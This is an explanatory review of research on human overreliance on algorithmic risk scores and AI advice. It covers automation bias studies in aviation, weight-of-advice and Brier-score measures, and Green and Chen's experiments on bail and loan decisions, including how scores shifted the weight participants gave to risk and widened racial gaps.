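# Overreliance on algorithmic risk scores: what forcing functions and explanations do to human judgement

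## What overreliance on a risk score is and how it is measured

A risk score, also called an algorithmic risk assessment, is a computed estimate of how likely a person is to have a bad outcome, such as a new arrest, a missed court date, an unpaid loan or a return to hospital. A judge, caseworker, lender or clinician sees the score before deciding that person's case. Overreliance means accepting the score's advice when it is wrong. Courts, agencies and hospitals that adopt scores usually leave the decision to a person, partly so that someone can catch the score's errors, and overreliance means that those errors go uncaught.

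American criminal justice has used risk assessment since at least the 1930s, according to The Appeal's journalistic guide, *Risk Assessment*. For decades, a psychologist, social worker or probation officer judged the risk. Actuarial assessments replace that expert's judgement with a statistical model. An algorithmic assessment is an actuarial one that a computer calculates.

### How past cases become a score

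A developer begins with records of people whose outcomes are known. Each record lists a few features, such as age and number of prior arrests, and the outcome that the score is meant to predict. A fitting procedure then finds a weight for each feature so that the weighted features together match the known outcomes as closely as possible. The computer applies the same weights to a new person's features and returns a probability.

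In *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021) built a score of this kind for an experiment, using data on 117,464 offenders sentenced by Pennsylvania's criminal courts. Police rearrested 41.9% of them within three years of release from prison or the start of community supervision. The researchers fitted the model on 70% of the records and kept the other 30% for testing, because a model can match the quirks of its training cases and then do worse on new ones.

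A good score should also be calibrated. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, call a score calibrated if, among all the people it assigns a given probability, about that fraction go on to have the outcome. A calibrated 30% risk of rearrest means that roughly 30 in every 100 people with that score will be rearrested, but it doesn't identify which 30. Many tools show a label instead of the probability. The Pretrial Risk Assessment of the US federal courts sorts defendants into five levels. The Appeal reports that fewer than 20% of the people at level five are charged with a new offence, but a reader could easily take that level to mean a risk of 80% or more. A judge who reads it that way will overestimate the danger even though the tool has worked as designed.

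The records also limit what any score can mean. Most criminal-justice tools use arrests as a proxy for crimes, but many crimes lead to no arrest and some arrests follow no crime, so the score partly reflects where police patrol. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, 2019) points out that the tools estimate risk under past policy, not under the options now open to the decision-maker. Suppose that hospitals have always given one group of patients intensive follow-up care. Few of those patients will have returned to hospital, so their scores will be low, and a clinician who skips the follow-up because of a low score will have misunderstood it.

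For these reasons among others, risk scores are advisory. They inform judges, "who are the final arbiters" (Green and Chen, *Disparate Interactions*). Judges also hear information that isn't in any database, such as the arguments of the defendant and the prosecutor. With that extra knowledge, a judge may correct a bad score, but may also wrongly depart from a good one.

### Right and wrong reliance

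In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) classify decisions made with AI advice by whether the advice is right and whether the person accepts it.

| | Person accepts the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| Advice is wrong | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

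Of the two kinds of error, they write, overreliance is the one that experiments find more often.

The scheme suits yes-or-no advice better than probabilities. A score of 30% is not simply wrong if the person is later rearrested, because three in ten people with that score should be. Researchers must either convert the probability to a yes or no at some cut-off, so that they can count wrong advice, or measure how far people move towards the score and whether this improves their estimates.

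Accounts of why people accept bad advice often refer to automation bias and anchoring. Automation bias is the tendency to let a machine's output replace one's own search for and weighing of evidence. Anchoring is the influence of a number seen first on a later estimate, which ends up too close to that number. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in 1974 as starting from an initial number and adjusting away from it, usually by too little. The two can occur separately. A caseworker who sees the score first and then reads the whole file may still anchor on the score, while one who relies on the score and never opens the file shows clear automation bias.

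The term "overreliance" describes behaviour without specifying its cause. Alberdi (2009) objected to the word because it can lead people to misdiagnose the errors and see training and new procedures as the obvious cure, when these address only some of the mechanisms involved.

### Automation bias in the cockpit

Research on automation bias began in aviation, where computers had taken over much of the navigation and fault detection. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, defined it as the errors people make when they use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". An omission error is failing to notice a problem because the machine gave no warning. A commission error is following a machine's instruction without checking it, or despite contrary evidence.

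*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment that compared people with and without a computer aid. Eighty undergraduates flew a simple simulator in which they tracked a target with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map. Half had a computer that announced events and told them what to do. Across 100 events, the computer failed to announce six and gave a false instruction on six more. The students knew that the aid could err and that the gauges and map never did.

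Students with the aid missed on average 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed 3.92 of the six false instructions, about 65%, although they could have caught each one by glancing at the gauges or the map. Excessive trust does not obviously explain this, because they underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that it was right about 82% of the time when it was right 94% of the time.

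A second experiment with 144 students tested ways to reduce the errors. Adding a second crew member made no difference, nor did showing the word "Verify" beside each instruction or telling students that they must check. Teaching students about the two kinds of error reduced the number of false instructions they obeyed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but the number of omissions did not change.

Skitka then ran three studies using paper scenarios that stated the reliability of the computer and the gauges side by side. When people had both sources in front of them, the preference for the computer disappeared and they did not discount the gauges. She concluded that the students in the simulator had mostly failed to look at the gauges.

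Professional pilots also relied too heavily on automation. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes simulated flights in which virtually all the pilots shut down an engine in response to a false engine-fire message, though they wrote afterwards that the message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire. In the study by Mosier and colleagues, pilots who felt accountable for their performance double-checked more and made fewer errors. However, the researchers found this correlation after the fact, and their own attempt to make pilots accountable had no significant effect.

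It is uncertain how far all this applies to a courtroom. A judge who doubts a risk score has no equivalent of the gauge a pilot can check at once, because the score concerns a future event.

### Three measures

The most direct measure is the share of wrong advice that people accept. This share can overstate the advice's influence, because someone may have reached the same wrong answer alone. A stricter count includes only cases in which a person first answered correctly and then switched to the machine's wrong answer. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) used this count in *Stuck on Suggestions*. They asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, and found a rate of about 7%. This figure is not comparable with the students' 65%, which covers every false instruction obeyed, whatever the student would have done unaided.

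For numerical estimates the usual measure is the weight of advice, which Rosbach and colleagues trace to work by Harvey and Fischer in 1997:

weight of advice = (revised estimate − first estimate) / (score − first estimate)

The weight of advice, which some papers call influence, measures how far a person moves from a first estimate towards the advice. Suppose a judge first puts the risk of re-arrest at 60%, sees a score of 30% and revises to 45%. The judge has moved 15 of the 30 points towards the score, so the weight of advice is (45 − 60) / (30 − 60) = 0.5. A value of 0 means the judge didn't move, and 1 means the judge fully adopted the score. The value is negative if the judge moves away from the score and above 1 if the judge overshoots it.

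*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) points out that the first estimate is essential, because people can arrive at a final answer close to the score from very different starting points. If the score is 30% and the final estimate is 32%, the weight of advice is 0.95 for someone who started at 70% but 0.33 for someone who started at 33%. To obtain the first estimate, experimenters often use an answer-first design, in which people record a judgement before seeing the advice and may then revise it. Recording that judgement may itself change how people treat the score. Rosbach and colleagues instead had their experts judge the images alone and then again with the machine's help two weeks later. This avoids that problem, but people may give a different number on a second look even without advice.

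The formula can also give extreme weights when the first estimate is close to the score. A person who moves from 31% to 28% after seeing a score of 30% gets a weight of 3, even though the estimate changed by only three percentage points. If the first estimate equals the score, the weight is undefined. Many researchers cut values off at 0 and 1, which Rosbach and colleagues warn can hide the true size of the effect.

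In the studies that Rosbach and colleagues review, people typically move about 30% of the way towards advice, and general practitioners who received computed cancer risks moved about 54%. Neither figure by itself shows that people relied on the advice too much. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) shows that if people average their own estimate with the advice according to how precise they think each is, giving the advice a weight of *w* means treating it as *w* / (1 − *w*) times as precise as their own estimate. This ratio is about 0.43 at a weight of 0.3, 1 at 0.5, and 3 at 0.75. Moving half-way is sensible if the score really is about as precise as the person's own estimate and independent of it, but it is too far if the score is much worse.

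Weight of advice must therefore be paired with a measure of accuracy, which for probabilities is commonly the Brier score. For a single case, this is the squared difference between the estimate and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. If the person in the judge's case is not rearrested, the first estimate of 60% has a Brier score of 0.6² = 0.36 and the revised estimate of 45% has one of 0.45² = 0.2025, so the risk score made the estimate more accurate. If the person is rearrested, the same revision raises the Brier score from 0.4² = 0.16 to 0.55² = 0.3025, so the estimate became less accurate. Because one case proves little, researchers average the Brier score over many cases.

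The measure comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a scoring rule that gave forecasters no reason to state anything except what they believed. His version adds the squared gaps for rain and for no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives twice the values used here. His benchmark was the score from forecasting the overall frequency every time. For the Pennsylvania offenders, answering 41.9% in every case would give an average of about 0.24 on the single-event scale. Estimates that don't score below this are no more accurate than the base rate.

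### A hundred invented cases

The share of wrong advice that people accept can be misleading on its own. In an invented example, three caseworkers use a score that gives yes-or-no advice in 100 cases and is right in 80. Because there are only two possible answers, a caseworker who rejects wrong advice always gets the right answer.

| Caseworker | Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | Right advice rejected (of 80) | Cases right (of 100) |
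|---|---|---|---|
| Always accepts | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| Rejects 25 times | 10 | 15 | 75 |
| Rejects 15 times | 10 | 5 | 85 |

The first caseworker has an overreliance rate of 100% and gets 80 cases right. The second has half that rate but gets only 75 right. The second caseworker does show discernment, rejecting half of the wrong advice and under a fifth of the right advice, whereas 25 rejections at random would have left about 65 cases right. But a fairly accurate score gives little wrong advice, and rejecting advice raises accuracy only if more than half of the rejected advice is wrong. The third caseworker meets that condition, with the same overreliance rate as the second. Whether a fall in overreliance is an improvement therefore depends on total accuracy.

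Data from Skitka's simulator show the same tension. Students with the aid made many errors on the twelve events where it failed, but they responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of all 100 events, compared with 83.68 for students without it.

### Predicting a risk and deciding what to do about it

Total accuracy measures prediction, but most people who see risk scores have to make decisions. A bail judge weighs the risk of re-arrest against the defendant's liberty. A caseworker considers what a family needs, and a lender may have to consider fairness between applicants as well as the risk of default. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2020) argue that more accurate predictions need not produce better decisions, because such decisions balance reducing risk against competing goals. They went on to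 test whether a score might even make decisions worse by drawing attention to risk at the expense of everything else.

An override is a decision that departs from what the score or its attached recommendation indicates. Not every override can be counted as an error of underreliance. A judge who releases a defendant with a high score may have rejected the estimate, or may have fully accepted it but thought that the harm of detention before trial outweighed the risk. Only the first could be underreliance, and the court record looks the same in both cases. To tell them apart, researchers need the judge's own estimate of the risk, called perceived risk, as well as the decision. Most experiments on re-arrest collect only predictions. Fogliato and colleagues note that these experiments exclude by design matters that would bear on a decision, such as culpability or the ability to pay bail.

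### Why researchers turned to forcing functions and explanations

If people follow bad advice because they never look at the other evidence, one remedy is to make them look. A cognitive forcing function, or forcing function for short, is a step at the moment of decision that interrupts quick acceptance and prompts deliberate thought. Examples include the answer-first design and a compulsory wait before the advice appears. The idea draws on the psychological distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, effortful thinking. The failure of Skitka's "Verify" label suggests that a reminder alone may be too weak. A forcing function is harder to ignore because the person must do something to get past it.

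An explanation is information, shown with the advice, about why the system gave it. It is meant to help people distrust a conclusion when the reasons for it are poor. Vasconcelos and colleagues report that in most earlier experiments, explanations did not reduce overreliance. They mention two suspected causes: the mere presence of an explanation may raise trust, and it may anchor people more firmly on the prediction. They propose instead that people skip checking an explanation because it often takes as much effort as doing the task unaided. In the work they review, forcing functions reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but people using them also accepted less of the right advice, which is the second caseworker's mistake.

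## Whether people can tell how accurate a score is: two experiments of 2019

People who make the final decision can correct a risk score only if they have some sense of when it is wrong and when their own judgement is better. In two experiments published in 2019, Ben Green and Yiling Chen of Harvard University found almost no sign that people have this sense, although parts of the test were very hard to pass.

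### Predicting bail violations for pay

For *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen built a risk-scoring model from US Department of Justice records on 47,141 felony defendants whom courts had released before trial. Of these, 29.8% violated the terms of their release by missing a court date, getting arrested again, or both. The model used age, type of offence, prior arrests, prior convictions and any earlier failure to appear. Given one defendant who violated and one who did not, it gave the violator the higher score about 67% of the time, an accuracy similar to that of the tools American courts use.

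The participants were 554 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each read profiles of 25 defendants and estimated, in steps of 10%, how likely each one was to violate. The profiles listed the model's five features plus race and gender. A randomly chosen 304 also saw the score. Everyone earned $2 plus up to $2 more for accuracy, and the average total was $3.54 for about 20 minutes' work.

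Green and Chen measured accuracy as 1 minus the Brier score, so higher is better, and an estimate of 50% gets 0.75 whether or not the defendant violates. Participants averaged 0.756 without the score and 0.786 with it, but the score alone reached 0.807. With a cut-off of 50%, participants without the score rated 17.7% of the defendants who did not violate as high risk. Seeing the score reduced this to 14.8%, but the score's own rate was 10.1%. Only 23.7% of the participants who saw the score were more accurate than it, and 64.1% were less accurate.

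All these accuracy figures are modest. Someone who ignored the profiles and answered 30% every time would have averaged about 0.791, slightly more than the participants who had both the profiles and the score.

Nobody in this experiment gave an estimate before seeing the score, so Green and Chen could not calculate each person's weight of advice in the usual way. Instead they compared the two groups' average estimates for the same defendant. On this measure the score's influence was 0.61, which means that participants who saw it moved, on average, more than halfway from the unaided estimate to the score. They would have done better if they had moved closer to it. Of the 156 people who described their strategy, the ten who copied the score averaged 0.81 and the nine who ignored it averaged 0.77. Those groups are tiny and chose their own strategies, but their averages fit the overall result.

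Participants therefore relied on the score too little, judged by total accuracy. They had few good reasons to depart from it, because race and gender were the only information they had that the model had not used. Judges hear more about each case, so they may have better reasons to depart from a score.

### Comparing confidence with accuracy

After assessing the last defendant, participants rated on a five-point scale how confident they were in their predictions, how accurate and fair they thought the score was, and how much it had influenced them. Green and Chen checked whether each rating rose with what it described, after adjusting for participants' backgrounds and other answers.

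Green and Chen found that participants judged their own accuracy poorly. The more confident they were, the less accurate they were, both with and without the score. This may be only because confident people gave more extreme answers, which the Brier score penalises heavily when they are wrong.

Participants' ratings of the score's accuracy had no detectable relationship with its actual accuracy. Each participant saw a different set of 25 defendants, and the score's average accuracy over a set ranged from 0.69 to 0.91. The same model produced all the scores, so these differences came largely from chance, and participants never learned what any defendant went on to do. It would therefore have been surprising if they had noticed the differences. Their ratings of fairness also did not follow the gap between the score's false alarms for Black and white defendants.

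Participants could, however, tell roughly how much the score had influenced them, though they seem not to have known whether using it that way was a good idea.

### Different responses to Black and white defendants

When the score was higher than the unaided estimate, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants. When it was lower, its influence was almost the same for both, at 0.61 and 0.60. Participants were therefore more willing to accept an increase in risk if the defendant was Black. The difference is small in percentage points, as the higher scores raised estimates by an average of 7.7 points for Black defendants and 6.4 for white defendants. When Green and Chen averaged the estimates for each defendant before comparing them, the gap was about the same size but no longer statistically significant.

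Participants also predicted a higher risk than the score in 30.0% of predictions about Black defendants and 22.0% of those about white defendants, and a lower risk in 29.2% and 37.2% respectively. Race itself did not explain these departures once Green and Chen controlled for the rest of the profile. Participants added risk for violent charges, prior arrests and missed court dates, which the score already included. This double-counting affected Black defendants more because they had longer records on average. Fogliato and colleagues later failed to reproduce the racial difference.

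### Six ways of presenting a score

The second experiment asked whether a better presentation would help. Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, set three standards for people who use a score:

- Accuracy: they should predict better with the score than without it.
- Reliability: they should be able to judge their own accuracy and the score's, and rely on the score accordingly.
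- Fairness: they should respond to it without bias by race, gender or other sensitive attributes.

In the two experiments, 1,156 Mechanical Turk workers predicted bail violations and 732 predicted whether borrowers would default on loans from Lending Club, a lending company that publishes anonymised records. Each person judged 40 cases in one of six versions of the task. The table gives the average accuracy in each version, again as 1 minus the Brier score.

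| Version | What participants saw | Bail | Loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| No score | The profile only | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Score alone | The profile and the score | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Default | The answer already set to the score, but free to change | Similar to score alone | Similar to score alone |
| Answer-first | The profile, then the score after a first estimate | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Explanation | The score and the features that raised or lowered it | Similar to score alone | Similar to score alone |
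| Feedback | The score, then the real outcome after each estimate | 0.751 | 0.779 |
| The score itself | – | 0.803 | 0.823 |

Every version except feedback reliably improved on having no score, so most met the accuracy standard. The answer-first design did best and was the only version significantly better than the score alone, but its lead was at most a twentieth of a standard deviation. Answering 30% every time would have earned about 0.781 for bail and 0.806 for loans, so even the answer-first group barely beat a constant guess.

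Much of the answer-first group's advantage was present before they saw the score for the case they were judging. The accuracy of their first estimates averaged 0.772 for bail and 0.799 for loans, well above that of people who never saw a score. This gain was roughly 70% of the group's total improvement over no score in bail cases and 75% in loans. Green and Chen concluded that earlier scores had trained people to make better predictions. People may simply have learned that most risks are fairly low. Because of this training, first estimates in an answer-first design aren't purely unaided after the first case, which matters for anyone using them to calculate the weight of advice.

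Participants who received feedback along with the score made less accurate predictions than those who saw the score alone. In the bail task, 42.9% of their first predictions matched the score, compared with an average of 26.4% of later ones. They also began to answer 0% or 100% much more often. The feedback showed only whether a person had violated, and many participants apparently concluded that a good prediction should be just as definite.

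### What changed and what did not

No version made people good judges of accuracy. In the ten combinations of task and presentation that included a score, participants' confidence never rose with actual accuracy, and in two it fell. Their ratings of the score never rose with its accuracy either. This was true even in the feedback version, where participants had seen the outcomes of all 40 cases, so a lack of information cannot fully explain the result.

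Green and Chen also tested whether people adjusted their reliance from case to case. A calibrated user would have moved further towards the score when it turned out to be close to the outcome. Only one of the ten combinations, loans with an explanation, showed this pattern. In the bail task, participants given the score alone, an explanation or feedback relied on the score less when it was more accurate. The remaining six combinations showed no relationship between reliance and accuracy. One positive result in ten, reversed in the other task, is weak evidence that explanations help people to spot errors.

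The case-by-case test is also harder than it sounds. Suppose that ten defendants have a score of 30% and three of them violate. The score gets 0.91 for each of the seven who do not and 0.51 for each of the three who do. To look calibrated within this group, a participant would have to rely on the score more for the seven, which requires telling apart people whom the model rated the same. Participants had little information that would help them do this. Failing this test is therefore different from missing a plain error, such as a score based on somebody else's criminal record. Green and Chen did not test whether people would notice such an error.

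Racial differences appeared in every version, but they were much smaller with the answer-first design. When the score was above the baseline estimate, its influence with the plain presentation was 0.50 for Black defendants and 0.12 for white defendants, a gap of 0.38, compared with 0.07 in the answer-first version. The two gaps are not quite comparable, because Green and Chen used each person's own first estimate as the baseline in the answer-first version and the average of the no-score group elsewhere. Participants' average departure from the score is a simpler measure that avoids this problem. With the score alone, it was 2.3 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants. The difference was 0.6 points with the answer-first design and 4.1 with feedback. The loan records did not include race, so the same comparison was not possible for borrowers.

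### How far this reaches to judges and lenders

The participants were Mechanical Turk workers, not judges or loan officers. Judges know more about bail and usually learn more about the tool. They may also be less willing to use it. Green and Chen cite a survey in which fewer than 10% of judges believed that an actuarial assessment could predict risk better than they could. If so, underreliance could be greater in court than in these experiments. Racial differences could be greater too, since a judge sees the defendant's face and name, while participants learned the defendant's race from a single word. On the other hand, participants who spent 20 minutes on 25 profiles had no career or reputation at stake and little time to learn how the tool behaved.

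The cases are also unrepresentative because they exclude defendants whom courts had detained and borrowers whom the lender had refused. Researchers left them out because they can check a prediction only if they know what happened. Professionals also lack this information. A judge may eventually hear that a released defendant missed court, but will never learn what a detained defendant would have done.

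### Feedback and confidence in later experiments

Recent work with AI advisers suggests that people can learn how reliable an adviser is if they get clear feedback. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), American psychology students discussed reasoning questions with a chatbot that argued for an assigned answer. In the third experiment, with 420 students, the chatbot was either right on all of the first four questions or wrong on all of them. On the fifth, it always argued against a correct answer that the student had given confidently.

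Students who had learned the right answer after each question gave in to the previously reliable chatbot 67% of the time and to the unreliable one 21% of the time. Students without this feedback gave in to the reliable chatbot 38% of the time and to the unreliable one 48% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. Some students saw only a one-line hint, which is closer to a risk score than a conversation. They followed it much less often, but again its past reliability affected how often they followed it only when they had feedback.

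This narrows the conclusion from 2019. Green and Chen's feedback may have failed because people can learn very little about a probability from one arrest. They can learn much more from one answer when an adviser is always right or always wrong. Most users of risk scores face the harder task of judging probabilities. Learning an adviser's record also doesn't help people spot its exceptional mistakes. The students with the most reason to trust the chatbot were the ones who most often gave up a correct answer on its advice.

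In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) asked 295 online participants to say whether faces were real or computer-generated, with advice that was wrong half the time. Participants agreed with 76% of the right advice and 43% of the wrong advice, and the researchers concluded that participants had used the advice strategically. But people in an earlier study got 67% of such faces right without any advice. At that accuracy, unaided answers would match about 67% of the right advice and 33% of the wrong advice. The advice therefore increased agreement about equally whether it was right or wrong, and participants' overall accuracy of 66% was no better than the earlier group's.

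Confidence can also rise while accuracy falls. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, chose questions about film details that their AI system nearly always got wrong. In the study that measured confidence, access to the system cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10% and raised average confidence from 29.6 to 75.9. Paying for right answers and charging for wrong ones raised accuracy with the system to 17% but hardly changed confidence. The researchers picked the questions to mislead, so these figures don't measure how often AI advice is wrong in general.

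Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, found a similar effect with more ordinary advice. Of 300 people, those randomly chosen to receive an AI-written event plan became more confident in both the AI and themselves. The researchers had deleted an important step from each plan, and participants who relied on the advice tended to miss it.

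In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants were more confident when the AI's advice was right than when it was wrong, but only by about 0.1 on a seven-point scale. Explanations made no difference to their confidence. The system's stated certainty had a somewhat larger effect, which is useful only if that certainty is a good guide to accuracy. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) argues for building systems that are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, because people can then use that confidence to decide which advice to follow.

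Participants in 2019 judged only one thing well, which was how far a score had changed their minds, and that accuracy may not extend to predicting how much they will use a tool. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), people expected to use AI 33% of the time across the easy and difficult versions of a set of tasks, but used it 47% of the time. The two results do not conflict, because predicting how often one will ask for help is different from recalling a score's influence. But an agency that asks its staff how much they expect to depend on a new tool may get too low an answer.

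## How a score changes the weight given to risk in bail and loan decisions

The 2019 experiments asked people only to predict. The usual argument for risk scores assumes that officials given a better estimate of risk will still weigh it against everything else as before. Green and Chen tested this assumption in an experiment run in May 2020 and published in 2021. They concluded that scores change how people weigh risk in both bail and loan decisions, but the experiment could not rule out another explanation for the loan result.

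### Two stages of a decision

Green and Chen divide a decision into two stages. The decision-maker first judges the risk, then weighs it against other considerations. Courts and policymakers generally expect a score to change only the first stage, but it may change both.

A change in the second stage is a change of policy, because how heavily a judge should weigh a possible re-arrest against a certain loss of liberty is a question for public debate. If merely seeing a score makes judges weigh risk more heavily, the policy changes without anyone having decided to change it.

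Comparing decisions made with and without a score cannot show whether the score changed the estimate of risk or the weight given to it. Suppose a loan officer rejects anyone whose risk of default seems to be above 30%, and estimates one applicant's risk at 25%. With a score, the officer rejects this applicant. The score may have raised the estimate to 35%, or the estimate may have stayed at 25% while the officer's cut-off fell to 20%. The two changes can also cancel out. If the estimate falls to 15% and the cut-off falls to 20%, the officer approves the loan as before, and a comparison of decisions would find no effect.

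Earlier experiments did not show whether a risk score changed how dangerous a defendant seemed or made danger count for more in the decision. Green and Chen cite one in which 83 law students, when they saw a risk score, gave a high-risk defendant a longer sentence and a low-risk defendant a shorter one. A later study of 340 judges who sentenced imaginary defendants did not separate the two explanations either.

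### Separate groups for predicting and deciding

Green and Chen recruited 2,685 American workers on Mechanical Turk and analysed the 2,140 who finished the task and passed comprehension and attention checks. Of these, 1,040 dealt with bail and 1,100 with government loans for home improvements. A tutorial explained the competing considerations in each setting. The loan programme, for example, existed to help low-income people who could not get affordable loans from banks, so avoiding default was only one of its aims.

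The bail score came from the same court records as in 2019, and the loan score came from 45,218 home-improvement loans made through Lending Club. Participants read short profiles drawn from a pool of 300 defendants or 300 borrowers. The score appeared as a probability in steps of 10%, with no recommendation.

Within each setting, half of the participants saw the score and half did not. Three-quarters of each half made 30 yes-or-no decisions, while the other quarter estimated the risk for 40 people. The participants who made decisions were not asked to estimate risk as well, because the question would have made them think about risk even without a score, which would have produced the effect the experiment was designed to measure.

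Green and Chen therefore used the predictors' estimates to approximate the risk that participants perceived when making decisions. For each defendant, they averaged the estimates of predictors who had not seen the score and applied that average to decisions made without it, then did the same with predictors who had seen the score for decisions made with it. Each average drew on about 18 estimates.

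They then fitted an equation to the decisions:

log-odds of a negative decision = *a* + *b* × risk + *c* × score + *d* × (risk × score)

A negative decision means detaining the defendant or rejecting the loan. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a 20% chance has odds of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, and any log-odds value converts back to a probability between 0 and 1. "Risk" is the perceived risk in units of ten percentage points. "Score" is 1 if the participant saw the risk score and 0 if not.

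The number *a* sets how often people make a negative decision when they perceive no risk, and *b* sets how steeply this rises with perceived risk. The last two terms test whether the score changes how people act on their estimates of risk. If it changed only the estimates, the same perceived risk would lead to the same decisions with or without the score, and both *c* and *d* would be zero. If *c* is above zero, the score makes people harsher at every level of perceived risk. If *d* is above zero, it makes them respond more sharply to each increase in perceived risk. The full model also allows for differences between participants, between the people they judged, and between early and late decisions.

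| | Bail | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds at zero risk, without the score (*a*) | −2.74 | −4.15 |
| Rise per 10 points of risk, without the score (*b*) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Change in the log-odds at zero risk with the score (*c*) | −1.14 | +0.74 |
| Change in the rise per 10 points with the score (*d*) | +0.27 | +0.05 |

All of these coefficients are statistically significant except the last, the +0.05 for loans.

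### Loans: lower perceived risk, no more approvals

The loan score reduced the average perceived risk from 38.5% to 24.3%, closer to the actual default rate of 15.3% among the 300 borrowers. Although participants thought the applicants were safer, they rejected about as many of them, 22.1% without the score and 23.1% with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

Average perceived risk is 38.5% without the score and 24.3% with it, but the coefficients give a probability of rejection of about 14% at both averages. Without the score, the log-odds of rejection are −4.15 + 0.60 × 3.85 = −1.84. With the score, the intercept rises to −4.15 + 0.74 = −3.41 and the increase per ten percentage points of perceived risk rises from 0.60 to 0.65, so the log-odds are −3.41 + 0.65 × 2.43 = −1.83.

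If the score had lowered perceived risk without changing the weight given to it, the log-odds of rejection would have been −4.15 + 0.60 × 2.43 = −2.69, a probability of about 6%. On this calculation, the better estimates alone should have cut rejections by more than half, but the greater weight given to risk cancelled the whole reduction.

The 14% is the probability for a typical applicant judged by a typical participant. The observed rates of 22% and 23% are higher because a low probability can rise further than it can fall, so strict participants and weak applicants raise the average more than lenient participants and strong applicants lower it.

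Seeing the score roughly doubled the odds of rejection at a given perceived risk. An applicant with a perceived risk of 30% had an 8.7% chance of rejection without the score and an 18.8% chance with it.

### Bail: a steeper response to risk

In the bail setting, average perceived risk changed little, from 40.6% to 38.9%, but participants gave more weight to it in their decisions. Each additional 10 points of perceived risk multiplied the odds of detention by 1.82 without the score and by 2.39 with it. The table gives the fitted rates of detention and rejection at four levels of perceived risk.

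| Perceived risk | Detained, no score | Detained, with score | Rejected, no score | Rejected, with score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17.7% | 10.5% | 5.0% | 10.8% |
| 40% | 41.6% | 39.8% | 14.7% | 30.7% |
| 60% | 70.2% | 78.8% | 36.3% | 61.6% |
| 80% | 88.5% | 95.4% | 65.0% | 85.2% |

The score made detention less likely for defendants with a perceived risk below about 42% and more likely for those above it. The average defendant's perceived risk was just below that point, and the overall detention rate fell from 44.5% to 42.1%.

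The detention rate fell more for white defendants, from 38.7% to 35.9%, than for Black defendants, from 47.7% to 45.5%. These rates imply that the gap between the two groups widened from 9.0 to 9.6 percentage points, but Green and Chen report a larger change, from 8.8 to 10.4 points. They do not explain the discrepancy, which may arise because one pair of figures averages over decisions and the other over defendants.

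The gap probably widened for two reasons. The score lowered the perceived risk of white defendants by 2.7 points but that of Black defendants by only 1.0. Also, when people respond more sharply to risk, the same difference in perceived risk leads to a larger difference in detention.

### Simulating a score that changes only the estimates

To measure how much of this came from the change in weighting, Green and Chen estimated what people would decide if a score changed their estimates of risk but not the weight they gave to it. No participants had behaved that way, so the researchers simulated these decisions. They fitted models of how participants predicted and decided, then applied them to 4,375 other defendants and 4,231 other borrowers from the same records.

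In the simulation, a score that changed only the estimates of risk would have reduced loan rejections from 22.2% to 14.9%. When the score also changed the weight given to risk, rejections came to 23.2%. The change in weighting therefore lowered approvals from 85.1% to 76.8% of applicants. The paper's abstract calls this an 8.3% reduction in government aid, but it is a drop of 8.3 percentage points, or nearly a tenth of approvals.

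In bail decisions, a score that changed only estimates of risk would not have significantly changed detention rates. The change in the weight given to risk reduced them by 4.9 percentage points for white defendants and 3.0 for Black defendants, which widened the simulated racial gap from 5.6 to 7.5 points. The "1.9%" in the abstract is this increase in percentage points, not the observed racial gap, which was larger both with and without the score.

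The bail shift was an improvement by some standards. Participants detained fewer people of both races, and if detention counts as a prediction that the defendant would violate, the share of correct decisions rose from 57.7% to 60.4%. Someone who mainly wants courts to stop jailing low-risk defendants could welcome this. Green and Chen object to the wider racial gap, and also to such changes arising as a side effect of a tool that officials adopted for another purpose.

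Green and Chen also report very small p-values for the simulated differences. Those tests compare 1,000 runs of the same fitted models, so they don't account for uncertainty about the models, and more runs would shrink the p-values without adding evidence. When they tested the models on people left out of the fitting, the predicted detention rates were wrong by about 6 points on average and the rejection rates by about 7, although the errors nearly cancelled out overall. The estimate of how much the weighting added to the racial gap depends entirely on the simulation, but the loan finding depends little on it because the observed rejection rate had not fallen.

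### Participants did not notice

After making their decisions, participants divided 100 points among four considerations according to how much a judge or loan agent should value each. Those who had seen the loan score gave the applicant's likelihood of paying 39 points on average, and those who had not gave it 41. For bail, preventing crime by locking people up got 30 points with the score and 31 without it. None of these differences was statistically significant. On another question, participants who had seen a score gave slightly less support to basing decisions on risk, although they had apparently given it more weight in their decisions.

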